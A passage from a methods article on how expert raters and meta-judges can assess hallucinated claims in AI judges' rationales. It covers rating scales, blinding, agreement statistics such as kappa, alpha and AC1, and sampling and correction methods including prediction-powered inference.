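|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and its conditions are met | Supported |
| Inferential support | The claim follows from the source through a definition, exception or cross-reference | Supported |
| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim | Absent, unless other evidence settles the claim |
| No address | The source covers the topic but not the claim | Absent, unless other evidence settles the claim |
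| Out of scope | The source doesn't apply, for example because of its date or jurisdiction | Absent, unless other evidence settles the claim |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim or makes it false in this situation | Contradicted |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none settles the point | Absent, if the rationale presents the point as settled |

The 30-day rule partly supports the claim, but the next paragraph of the rules contradicts the claim. Raters should therefore compare each claim with all the evidence, not just the passage the rationale cites.

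To try out their approach, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 short answers to six legal questions. Six of the answers applied a default rule or assumption without checking that it fitted the case. All six passed the checks for real and relevant sources, but five lacked warrant. They wrote these answers to show that an answer can pass on one label and fail on another, so the result doesn't measure how often real models make such mistakes.

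As in automated checks, the scale should keep "absent" and "contradicted" as separate ratings. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, physicians counted fabrications, omissions and inaccuracies in hospital records. A fabrication was anything the patient's data didn't contain or directly contradicted, so the count doesn't show which was more common.

### Letting raters say that they can't tell

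Without a "cannot tell" option, experts have to guess when they can't label a claim because it is vague, the evidence is ambiguous or the subject is outside their field. Choosing "absent" in these cases would be wrong, because that label means the expert checked the evidence and didn't find the claim there.

Experts may not use a "cannot tell" option even when the scale includes one. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, clinicians rated symptoms in three scenarios and could mark a symptom "not assessable". Their most common rating differed from the reference on 69 items. In 44 of these, the reference was "not assessable" but the clinicians had marked the symptom as absent or present. GPT-5.1 tended to make the opposite mistake. In 28 of its 84 errors, it called a symptom "not assessable" when the reference was "absent". Rater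 training should therefore include some claims for which "cannot tell" is the right answer. Having raters briefly note why they couldn't tell will also help to distinguish cases where the rationale was too vague from cases where the rater lacked the expertise.

It is better to remove a question that nobody can answer with the material available. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* dropped two of the nine questions in an older version of the clinical instrument for this reason.

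### What raters should see and what to hide

Raters should read the evidence before they label anything, because a fluent summary can shape what they expect to find in the source. In the digital scribe study, the students who rated summaries of consultations had to listen to the full recording first.

Raters should also have exactly the same evidence as the judge. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) had language models score symptoms from interview transcripts and write a short rationale for each score. Two experts then examined the 15 cases in which the best model's scores differed most from the human researchers' scores. In two of these cases (13%), the experts decided the model's score was right given the transcript. The researchers had probably used information that wasn't in the transcript.

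Several other facts should be hidden from raters for at least part of the task:

- **The model's name.** A rater who knows that a famous model wrote the rationale may be more forgiving. In the study of hospital records, the physicians didn't know whether a model or a senior physician had written each one.
- **Other people's and models' ratings.** Yang and colleagues hid the judge model's scores from the human raters who checked them. Agreement between the two would have meant less otherwise.
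- **The judge's verdict.** Raters should first infer it from the rationale, as the annotators of *PRIMEAPE* did.
- **The correct verdict.** A rater who knows that the verdict was wrong will look harder for false claims, and may overlook them when it was right.

The clinicians in *ClinicRealm* saw the patient's data, the model's output and the true outcome together, which makes sense for an analysis of why predictions failed. The most common error in false alarms was a factual inconsistency or hallucination. However, the clinicians knew that these predictions were wrong and may have searched them more carefully for errors, so it is hard to say how much of this pattern reflects the model.

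### The order of the questions

Some of these requirements conflict. Raters need to judge which verdict a rationale supports before they learn the actual verdict, and ideally before they read the evidence. But they need to know the verdict to decide whether a false claim was decisive. The simplest solution is to reveal the material in stages and lock each answer before showing the next part.

The psychosis study includes a version of the initial, masked stage, in which experts read 10% of the best model's rationales and scored the symptoms from these alone. Their severity scores correlated strongly with the model's ($r = 0.87$), so the rationales generally contained enough information to support the scores. Zhu and colleagues also had the experts assess how accurately the rationales represented the transcripts.

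It is harder to decide when raters should check for omissions. Ideally, they would read the evidence and write down the important points before seeing the rationale, because they are less likely to notice a missing point after reading a persuasive argument about something else. But a rater who has studied the evidence may fill in gaps in the masked rationale. If there are enough raters, different people can check for omissions and rate the masked rationale. With only one or two, it is probably better to start with the masked rationale and use a list of important points that someone else has prepared.

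### Training raters and settling disagreements

The seven physicians who used PDSQI-9 had more training than most raters get. Three senior physicians had rated three example summaries, which served as reference cases in a live session. The raters then had practice days when they could ask questions and raise disagreements. After that, they each rated three more examples and started on the main set only after reaching agreement.

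The examples for judge rationales should include cases that raters are likely to find difficult, such as a true claim that doesn't support the verdict, a false claim that doesn't affect it, and a correct quotation from an outdated source.

Some disagreements will remain, so a study needs a rule for settling them. In *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, three reviewers independently rated answers to medical questions and a fourth settled any differences, all without knowing which model had written each answer. The Japanese bar exam study had only one expert per subject, so it couldn't settle disagreements this way. Whoever settles the disagreements should keep the original ratings, since they show how reliable the raters were. Taranukhin and Shwartz warn against forcing a consensus when the law is unsettled.

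### An illustrative scale

The following scale combines these choices. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

| Stage | What the rater sees | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rationale, without the verdict | Which verdict does it support? | Each possible verdict, or cannot tell |
| 2 | The evidence and a list of the rationale's claims | Does the evidence support each claim? | Supported, absent, contradicted or cannot tell |
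| 3 | The judge's verdict as well | How much does each absent or contradicted claim matter to the argument? | Decisive, supporting or incidental |
| 4 | The same material | Does the rationale leave out anything that should have affected the verdict? | No, or yes with the missing point |

Each answer about importance needs an anchor:

- **Decisive:** without the claim, the rest of the rationale no longer supports the verdict.
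- **Supporting:** the claim is a reason for the verdict, but the remaining true claims are enough.
- **Incidental:** the claim isn't a reason for the verdict.

Two false claims can each seem unnecessary to the verdict because the other would still support it. Raters should therefore cross out all the faulty claims together. If what remains no longer supports the verdict, every faulty claim that served as a reason for it counts as decisive.

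In the clinical example, one judge returned "inaccurate" with the rationale "The notes record no allergy, but the summary lists one." A rater would complete the scale like this:

1. The masked rationale supports "inaccurate", so it is consistent with the verdict.
2. "The notes record no allergy" is contradicted, because the notes list a penicillin allergy. "The summary lists an allergy" is supported.
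3. The false claim is decisive. Without it, the rationale says only that the summary lists an allergy, which is no reason to call the summary inaccurate.
4. The rationale leaves out the difference between five and seven days of azithromycin, which is the real reason to reject the summary.

The rationale fails because its only argument depends on a false claim. The scale has no question about process faithfulness because raters can't judge it from the text. "Decisive" describes the claim's role in the written argument, not its effect on the model.

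### Turning labels into a result

The simplest summary is the share of claims that the evidence supports. But the same share can describe very different rationales. Suppose three judges reject the clinical summary, and each gives a rationale with five claims, one of them false:

- **A:** "Both texts name azithromycin. The summary gives seven days and lists a penicillin allergy, but the notes record no allergy."
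- **B:** "Both texts name azithromycin. The notes give five days but the summary gives seven, and it leaves out the allergy."
- **C:** "Both texts name azithromycin. The notes give five days but the summary gives seven. The summary is three sentences long."

(The statement about azithromycin counts as two claims, one about each text.) The table compares four ways to score them. The penalty points are arbitrary: 10 for a decisive fault, 3 for a supporting one and 1 for an incidental one.

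| Rationale | False claim | Claims supported | Penalty points | Fail for any fault | Fail for a decisive fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The notes record no allergy (decisive) | 80% | 10 | Fail | Fail |
| B | The summary leaves out the allergy (supporting) | 80% | 3 | Fail | Pass |
| C | The summary is three sentences long (incidental) | 80% | 1 | Fail | Pass |

Rationale A scores 80% even though none of its true claims gives a reason for the verdict. A judge could raise the score further by adding obvious facts. Fifteen more true claims about the drug's name and the wording of the texts would bring A to 95%.

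An average can also fail to penalize omissions. Havaldar and colleagues give each claim 1 for a complete match with an expert criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none, then average the scores. An explanation that cites only one criterion, such as the patient's age, can therefore get full marks. Their method also gives zero to both unsupported claims and true but irrelevant ones.

Weights reduce the problem of padding but don't remove it. Taranukhin and Shwartz give each claim a weight $w(c)$ based on how much harm it could do, and calculate

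$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_{c \in F} w(c)}{\sum_{c \in E} w(c)}$$

where $E$ is the set of claims and $F$ is the faulty ones among them. If an answer has a wrong deadline with a weight of 5 and four correct background claims with a weight of 1 each, its error is 5/9, or 56%, compared with 20% without weights. But sixteen more correct background claims would bring the weighted error back down to 20%.

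They therefore add a veto to another of their scores, which measures whether the model was right to answer, ask for more facts or decline. On a high-risk question, an answer that states an unsupported deadline, or a similar claim, as settled law gets zero on this score, however many correct background claims it makes.

Failing every rationale that has at least one fault matches the definition of a hallucinated rationale, but it penalises longer rationales. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being faulty, about 23% of rationales with five claims will fail, and 64% of those with twenty. When nearly everything fails, the rule also stops distinguishing between judges. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested legal agents, models that search for sources and work through a problem in steps, on deliberately hard questions. A judge model checked for 27 types of error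 and found at least one in 89% to 99% of each system's attempts.

Zhou and colleagues also measured density, the share of applicable error types that appeared in an attempt. In one set-up, 91% of GPT-5.4's attempts and 99% of Qwen3.5-9B's contained an error. The density of errors in planning, memory and tool use differed much more clearly, at 17% for GPT-5.4 and 47% for Qwen.

A rule that fails a rationale only for a decisive fault avoids the worst effects of length and padding, and it is the best of these rules for deciding whether a reader can rely on the argument. But it depends heavily on the raters' judgement and leaves out all other faults. In the psychosis study, 2.7% of the rationales contained an invention that affected the score, usually a statement that symptoms were distressing or disrupted daily life when the transcript didn't mention this. Zhu and colleagues point out that they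 counted only inventions that affected the score, and that others could still affect a patient's later care.

A false claim can be dangerous even when it is incidental to the argument. Suppose a judge model correctly rejects the summary for its wrong duration, but its rationale also includes the false claim that the patient has no allergies. That claim doesn't affect the verdict, but a clerk might act on it. When people will use the rationale as well as the verdict, raters should mark a claim's possible harm separately from its role in the argument.

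Claims marked "cannot tell" shouldn't count as either true or false. If three claims out of five are supported, one is contradicted and one is unclear, the share of supported claims should be reported as a range from 60% to 80%. If the verdict depends on the unclear claim, the rationale should neither pass nor fail until someone with the missing expertise or evidence has checked that claim.

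## How reliable expert raters are

Even with careful anchors, two experts may label the same rationale differently. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask experts to rate the same items independently, then measure their agreement. Labels that depend heavily on who gave them are a poor standard for testing a judge. But high agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, since both experts can make the same mistake.

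### Correcting for chance

Suppose two physicians each read 100 rationales and flag the ones that contain a hallucination. They both flag the same 2, both pass the same 90, and each flags 4 that the other passes. Their raw agreement is 92%, but each passes 94% of the rationales, so they would agree most of the time even if each chose 6 rationales to flag at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

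$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. By chance, the physicians would both pass a rationale with probability $0.94 \times 0.94$ and both flag it with probability $0.06 \times 0.06$. Adding these gives a $p_e$ of about 0.887, which makes kappa about 0.29.

Plain kappa treats any two different scores as equally far apart, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa allows for the distance:

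$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that one rater scores $i$ and the other $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share to expect by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that pair of scores. A common penalty is the squared difference, which is 1 for a 4 against a 5 and 16 for a 1 against a 5.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

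$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from pooling all the ratings and pairing them at random. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with labels, ranks or numbers. For the physicians, $D_o$ is 0.08 and $D_e$ is about 0.113, so alpha is also about 0.29.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance differently. With two labels,

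$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of items that the raters flag. For the physicians $\pi$ is 0.06, so $p_e$ is about 0.113 and AC1 is about 0.91. Kappa's estimate of chance assumes that raters could be guessing on every item, at their usual rates. AC1 assumes that they guess only on hard items, and that there are few of those when nearly everything gets the same label.

### When hallucinations are rare

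The same ratings score 0.91 on AC1 because the physicians agree about nearly all the sound rationales, but 0.29 on kappa because each physician confirms only two of the six rationales that the other flags. Two other sets of 100 rationales make the difference clearer.

| | Both flag | Only one flags | Both pass | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two physicians | 2 | 8 | 90 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
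| Raters who never flag the same rationale | 0 | 12 | 88 | 88% | −0.06 | 0.86 |
| Raters who see many hallucinations | 46 | 8 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

AC1 would be 0.86 even if the two raters never flagged the same rationale, so a high AC1 is little evidence that raters can find hallucinations. Kappa, by contrast, can change a lot with only a few cases. If the physicians had jointly flagged 3 rationales instead of 2, and each had flagged 3 others alone, kappa would have risen to 0.47. When hallucinations are rare, a study should publish the four counts along with any coefficient. It should also report how often one rater confirmed another's flag, which was 33% of the time here.

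*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, shows a gap of this kind. When its annotators checked individual claims for factual consistency, their majority agreement rate was 92%, but their alpha was only 0.61. The choice of statistic can also change which judge looks better. GPT-5.4 matched the human labels slightly more often than GPT-5.5 (90.8% versus 90.7%), but its kappa was lower (0.77 versus 0.79).

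### Rating explanations of factual errors

In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, an early large study of this kind, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) asked sixteen models whether a summary sentence was consistent with a news article, and why. Two hired annotators labelled more than 3,600 explanations from cases where the model had correctly reported an inconsistency. They used five labels, from entirely correct to incorrect, and did not know which model had written each explanation.

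Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard explained the error correctly more than half the time, and nine of the sixteen models did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were more accurate than Claude's, but it gave only about half as many correct explanations.

More than one person labelled roughly 200 explanations, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.72. Laban and colleagues call this moderate agreement, while *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) calls a kappa of 0.73 substantial, so these labels are not much help in comparing studies.

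In the follow-up *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) planted a subtle error in each summary. Two of the researchers labelled about 1,200 explanations, and their agreement on the 300 they both labelled was high (kappa 0.81). They used only three labels and had a reference explanation of each planted error, which may have made agreement easier. Of 350 explanations that were at least partly wrong, 45% attributed the error to an unrelated passage. Another 29% identified the error but added something irrelevant.

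More recent models often give good reasons that differ from an expert's. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, tested three models on 84 false claims, each of which misrepresented a real scientific study. The standard was a published expert review of each claim. GPT-5 rejected the claim for the same reasons as the reviewer in 32% of cases, Qwen3-32B in 15% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 8%. (Claude's figure is low partly because it called the claims incorrect less than half the time.)

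But when the researchers split GPT-5's explanations into 158 lines of argument, they accepted 82% of them, although only 19% matched the expert's. To be accepted, the others had to be true to the study, relevant, and sufficient to reject the claim. This check was not very independent, because one researcher compared the arguments with the studies and GPT-5 was among the three models that scored relevance and sufficiency. Still, the result is further evidence that an expert's list can omit a valid reason.

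### Subject experts and model judges

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert compared 25 pairs of answers in their own field and explained every choice, and GPT-4 did the same.

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
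| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

These are raw agreement percentages, and guessing between two answers would give 50%. If each answer won about half the time, the dietitians' 75% would correspond to a kappa of 0.5 and GPT-4's 64% to 0.28. Each of GPT-4's percentages also corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 25, so telling it to act as an expert may have added agreement on only one pair in each field.

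The explanations are more informative than the percentages. Experts objected to misleading or harmful advice, such as suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, and GPT-4 often failed to mention these problems. It tended to praise detail and repeat points from the answers, whereas the experts used knowledge that was in neither answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a model judge's assessments often differed from those of experts, in this case the official committee for a Polish legal qualifying exam.

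In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) studied a different kind of rationale, passages extracted from the case itself. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then used two techniques to extract the passages that best explained each prediction. For ten cases, a legal expert also selected passages. A second expert then rated all 30 sets of passages, deciding whether each set supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one.

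The second expert found that nine of the ten sets from one extraction technique, ISR, and seven of the ten from the other, MaRC, failed on both counts. Many fragments were unintelligible, such as "stated that, based". The disagreement in the paper's title is therefore between experts and extraction techniques, and the main study can't show how often two experts would disagree.

A training exercise, in which four experts rated individual fragments from five other cases, provides some evidence of how reliable expert raters are. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for MaRC's fragments and 0.53 for ISR's. A majority of the experts considered only 13 of MaRC's 159 fragments and 8 of ISR's 170 supportive, so the lower alpha may partly reflect how rare that label was.

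Namazov and colleagues also compared three model graders with the second expert. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest agreement, with a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). Showing the models examples of the expert's ratings lowered Llama's kappa to 0.30 and raised Gemma 2's from −0.03 to 0.20. With 30 documents and intervals this wide, it is hard to say whether any of these graders is useful.

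### One exam answer, three very different scores

Official examiners can disagree widely too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained Thai bar examiners give marks out of 10 to the same 15 essay answers. Although all three had the official grading rules and a model answer, they gave one essay a 1, a 7 and an 8.

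The examiners agreed that the candidate had reached the right conclusion and relied on the idea of good faith, but hadn't cited Section 1023/1, the provision the model answer treats as decisive. Under the rules, a right conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good". The rules don't specify which category applies when a decisive citation is missing. One examiner chose "unusable" and the other two chose "good", and they split the same way on two more answers to that question.

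Alpha was 0.36 over all 15 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.71. It was −0.34 on the five answers to the disputed question, meaning the examiners disagreed more than chance would predict, and 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions. Most of the disagreement came from three answers and one gap in the rules, so the low overall alpha is not good evidence that the panel was generally unreliable.

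The researchers gave the same task to 26 model judges. On the three disputed answers, 22 of them scored close to the two lenient examiners and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano scored close to the strict examiner, and only on two of the three answers. Three strong models agreed with each other more than the examiners did (alpha of 0.77), but that doesn't make their reading of the rules more correct. Anyone who picks a judge for its agreement with this panel's average will also adopt the lenient reading, probably without noticing.

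### Three reasons for disagreement

Raters can disagree because one of them was careless, because the scale is ambiguous, or because experts in the field dispute the point. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to find out which one caused the disagreement.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples in which earlier annotators had labelled whether a document supported a statement. They selected 344 in which a model disagreed with the label and gave reasoning that three model judges approved. Two raters decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and, separately, whether anything about the case was debatable.

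The raters agreed on only 52.4% of the cases at first. They reviewed the mismatches, including 106 cases in which they disagreed about the reasoning although neither had found anything debatable. They then decided that the original label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and another 159 cases were ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved one specialised fact-checking model from second place to fifth among nine.

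A rater who changes their answer after seeing the relevant passage again was probably careless the first time. A second look helps, as does requiring raters to copy the passage that supports each label. Adding raters also helps, because they are unlikely to make careless mistakes on the same items.

**An ambiguous scale** is the likely cause when raters agree on the facts but put them in different categories, as the Thai examiners did. Adding raters doesn't solve this, because a majority vote only shows which reading of the scale is more popular. Averaging can be worse. The mean of 1, 7 and 8 is 5.3, which falls in the band for "acceptable" reasoning, a category none of the examiners chose.

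The remedy is to clarify the anchor and have everyone rate the affected items again. The four legal experts in the European Court study revised their guidelines over four rounds, using twelve pilot decisions. A rule could also settle many of the ambiguous cases that Seo and colleagues found. About 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United, and 10% on how precise a number had to be. Vague wording and incomplete documents were more common causes of ambiguity, and "cannot tell" may be the right answer in those cases.

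**A real dispute** exists when raters understand both the evidence and the scale and still disagree. Dietitians, for example, work in a field with conflicting advice and changing guidelines. It is better to publish their disagreement and compare the judge with each position separately. The Thai case may also be a dispute. One more sentence in the rules would make the scores consistent, but the examiners might still disagree about how much a missing citation should lower the score.

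### Persuasion, missed errors and fatigue

A fluent rationale may convince a rater who hasn't checked it. None of these studies tested this directly by giving raters the same false claims in better and worse prose. But lay people agreed with GPT-4 more often than dietitians and psychologists did, perhaps because lay people and GPT-4 both favored fluent answers that an expert could see were wrong. Hiding the model's name doesn't remove this risk, because raters still read the same prose.

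Persuasive arguments may also have led Seo and colleagues' raters to include some defensible labels among the 117 they judged wrong. The raters read a model's argument against each original label, and they saw only arguments that model judges had found complete, coherent and sound.

The evidence that people miss errors is firmer. GPT-4 reported inconsistencies in 101 summaries that an existing benchmark listed as consistent. Laban and colleagues had an annotator check its explanations, and 80 of the explanations identified a real error. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, people reviewed possible errors suggested by a model and found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent.

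The original annotators missed these errors even though they were supposed to compare each summary with its source. A rater who never opens the source would have no way to catch the false claim about the allergy in the clinical example. These studies don't measure how many more invented details experts miss when they skip the source, but a study could do so by planting false claims and recording whether each rater opened the source.

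Fatigue probably also makes raters less reliable. Seo and colleagues' raters needed about four minutes per case, so two ratings of all 344 would take roughly 46 hours. The legal experts in the European Court study spent about an hour on each decision during training. Neither study reports whether accuracy fell as the work went on. Planted claims spread through a session would show whether it did. Giving each rater the items in a different order, as Szymanski and colleagues did, keeps fatigue from always affecting the same ones.

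### The cause of the verdict

Even careful, rested experts who fully agree can't see what caused a verdict, because the text doesn't show it. For example, in the European Court study, Namazov and colleagues tested whether the extracted fragments alone preserved the classifier's prediction, and whether removing them weakened it. MaRC's fragments scored highest on both tests, but the expert found most of them useless as legal reasons.

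Both results can be true. The expert's rejection shows that the fragments are a bad argument for a violation, but the classifier may still have relied on them. However, MaRC did not rank first in a further test, which retrained the classifier without the fragments.

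## Combining automated checks with a sample of expert ratings

Experts rarely have time to read every rationale. Junior physicians who used PDSQI-9 took a median of eleven minutes per evaluation, and at that rate one person would need over 1,800 hours to read 10,000 rationales. A meta-judge can read them all but makes mistakes. The usual compromise is to run the meta-judge on every rationale, have experts label a random sample, and use their labels to estimate the meta-judge's error.

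Suppose a judge has written 10,000 rationales and experts can label 300. The meta-judge flags 20% of the rationales as hallucinated. It flags 70% of the hallucinated rationales (a sensitivity, or recall, of 0.70) and passes 90% of the sound ones (a specificity of 0.90).

| | Flagged | Passed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Hallucinated | 1,167 | 500 | 1,667 |
| Share hallucinated | 58% | 6% | 16.7% |

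### Why experts should also read what passed

Hallucinations are much more likely among the flagged rationales, but if experts saw only those, they would miss the 500 hallucinations that passed, and nobody could estimate how many there were.

Hallucinations that pass a consistency check are also likely to be the convincing ones, such as the rationale in the clinical example that overlooked the recorded allergy but fitted its verdict. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, 98% to 100% of the model-written rationales in the training data supported their verdicts, but a model checker found only 80% to 86% of them grounded in the image. Experts who read only the inconsistent rationales would have missed nearly all of the ungrounded ones.

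A stratified sample fixes this by taking some rationales from each group. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, experts received 15 items from each of nine models for each type of score, spread evenly over the judge's score levels. Their sheets showed neither the model nor the judge's label. Such a sample overrepresents the rare levels, and the paper warns that the statistics describe the sample rather than the raw output.

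To estimate the rate for all the rationales, each group has to count according to its real size:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar y_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of rationales in group $h$, $N$ is the total number of rationales, and $\bar y_h$ is the share of the group's sample in which experts found hallucinations. Suppose experts read 150 flagged rationales and 150 that passed, and find hallucinations in 88 of the flagged ones and 9 of the others. The unweighted rate is 97 out of 300, or 32%. The weighted rate is $0.2 \times 58.7\% + 0.8 \times 6\%$, or 16.5%, which is close to the true rate.

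Sampling each group in proportion to its size (60 flagged and 240 passed) makes the weights unnecessary. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend this as a starting point. They tested sampling plans on data that people had already fully labelled, revealing only the labels for the items each plan selected, so they could compare every estimate with the right answer.

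Some of the unequal plans did better, but others did worse. Error could increase when a plan took few labels from items the automatic judge scored confidently, because human labels on those items sometimes varied a lot. In the made-up case, the best split in theory is about 100 flagged and 200 passed, but it lowers the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.7 points. That gain is small, and it requires reading fewer of the passed rationales, which contain the meta-judge's misses.

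Using the first labels to decide where to sample next also had mixed results. It lowered the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight tests on preference data. With this method, the usual 95% confidence intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time.

### When experts find nothing

If experts read 300 randomly chosen rationales and find no hallucinations, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 hallucinations among 10,000 rationales. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no hallucinations about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

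If all $n$ sampled items are clean, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean items. For a rare but dangerous claim, such as a false statement that a patient has no allergies, searching all the rationales for allergy claims and having experts read the matches is probably better.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The meta-judge's flags include false alarms and leave out the hallucinations it missed. If the true rate is $\theta$, then

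$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the made-up case, this is $(0.20 + 0.90 - 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 - 1)$, or 16.7%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction for imperfect medical tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models, along with a confidence interval.

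The correction is exact when the sensitivity and specificity are known, but it is very sensitive to errors in them. With a specificity of 0.85 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would be 9.1%, and with 0.95 it would be 23.1%. If the 300 expert labels are used to estimate both sensitivity and specificity, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The average of the 300 labels alone, without the meta-judge, has a standard error of 2.15 points.

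Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. They tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 for both to be accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

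### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the experts' rate in the sample, then adjusts for any sign that the sample is unusual:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the sample that experts found hallucinated, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the shares that the meta-judge flagged among the other 9,700 rationales and in the sample. The plain method sets $\lambda$ to 1. The tuned method, often called PPI++, uses the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance; here $\lambda$ is about 0.5.

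Suppose experts find hallucinations in 19% of the sample, while the meta-judge flags 22% of the sample and 20% of the rest. Hallucinations are probably slightly more common in the sample than in the rest, so both methods lower the experts' figure. The plain method subtracts the full two-point difference between the meta-judge's rates, giving 17%, and the tuned method subtracts one point, giving 18%.

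| Method, with 300 expert labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 3.3 points |
| Experts alone | 2.15 points |
| Plain PPI | 2.14 points |
| Tuned PPI | 1.8 points |
| Proportional sample of flagged and passed rationales | 1.8 points |

The plain method hardly helps because it uses the experts' labels to estimate the meta-judge's net error. The two disagree on 13.3% of the rationales, almost as many as the 16.7% that are hallucinated, so one quantity is nearly as hard to estimate as the other. In numbers, the variance is

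$$\frac{0.16}{9{,}700} + \frac{0.132}{300}$$

where 0.16 is the variance of the flags and 0.132 is the variance of the difference between flag and label. With experts alone, it is $0.139/300$.

Tuning reduces the experts-only variance by a fraction of roughly $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the flags and the experts' labels, which is 0.31 here. Reaching the same precision with experts alone would take about 430 labels, about 43% more than with the meta-judge. Running the meta-judge on an unlimited number of rationales would raise this figure only to 45%.

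A proportional stratified sample does as well as prediction-powered inference (PPI) because both use the same information, the automatic scores. This explains why Liu and colleagues found that correcting an estimate after stratifying helped so little. With ten groups based on the automatic score, the best such correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Anyone who has already stratified their sample probably doesn't need PPI.

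In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in large samples, plain PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. They also compared the methods on votes between pairs of chatbots, using about 40 to 50 human labels per pair. The 90% confidence intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 76 to 96 with the correction, which is too wide to be of much use.

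Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the calculation around to plan how many labels to buy. Let $n^*$ be the number of labels that experts alone would need, $N$ the number of rationales that the meta-judge reads and $\pi$ the share that experts also label. The two designs are equally precise when

$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}(1-\rho^2)\right]$$

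In the made-up case, 208 labels would give the same precision as 300 without the meta-judge. Running the meta-judge on more rationales could never reduce the number of labels needed below $300 \times (1 - 0.31)$, or about 206. A pilot study has to estimate $\rho^2$, and if that estimate is too high, the main study will have too few labels.

These methods all assume that the expert ratings are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels carry over into the judge's measured error rates. If the experts miss a fifth of the hallucinations and raise no false alarms, every method will estimate a hallucination rate of about 13.3% instead of 16.7%, and the interval will be narrow even though the estimate is wrong.

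### How many labels a meta-judge can save

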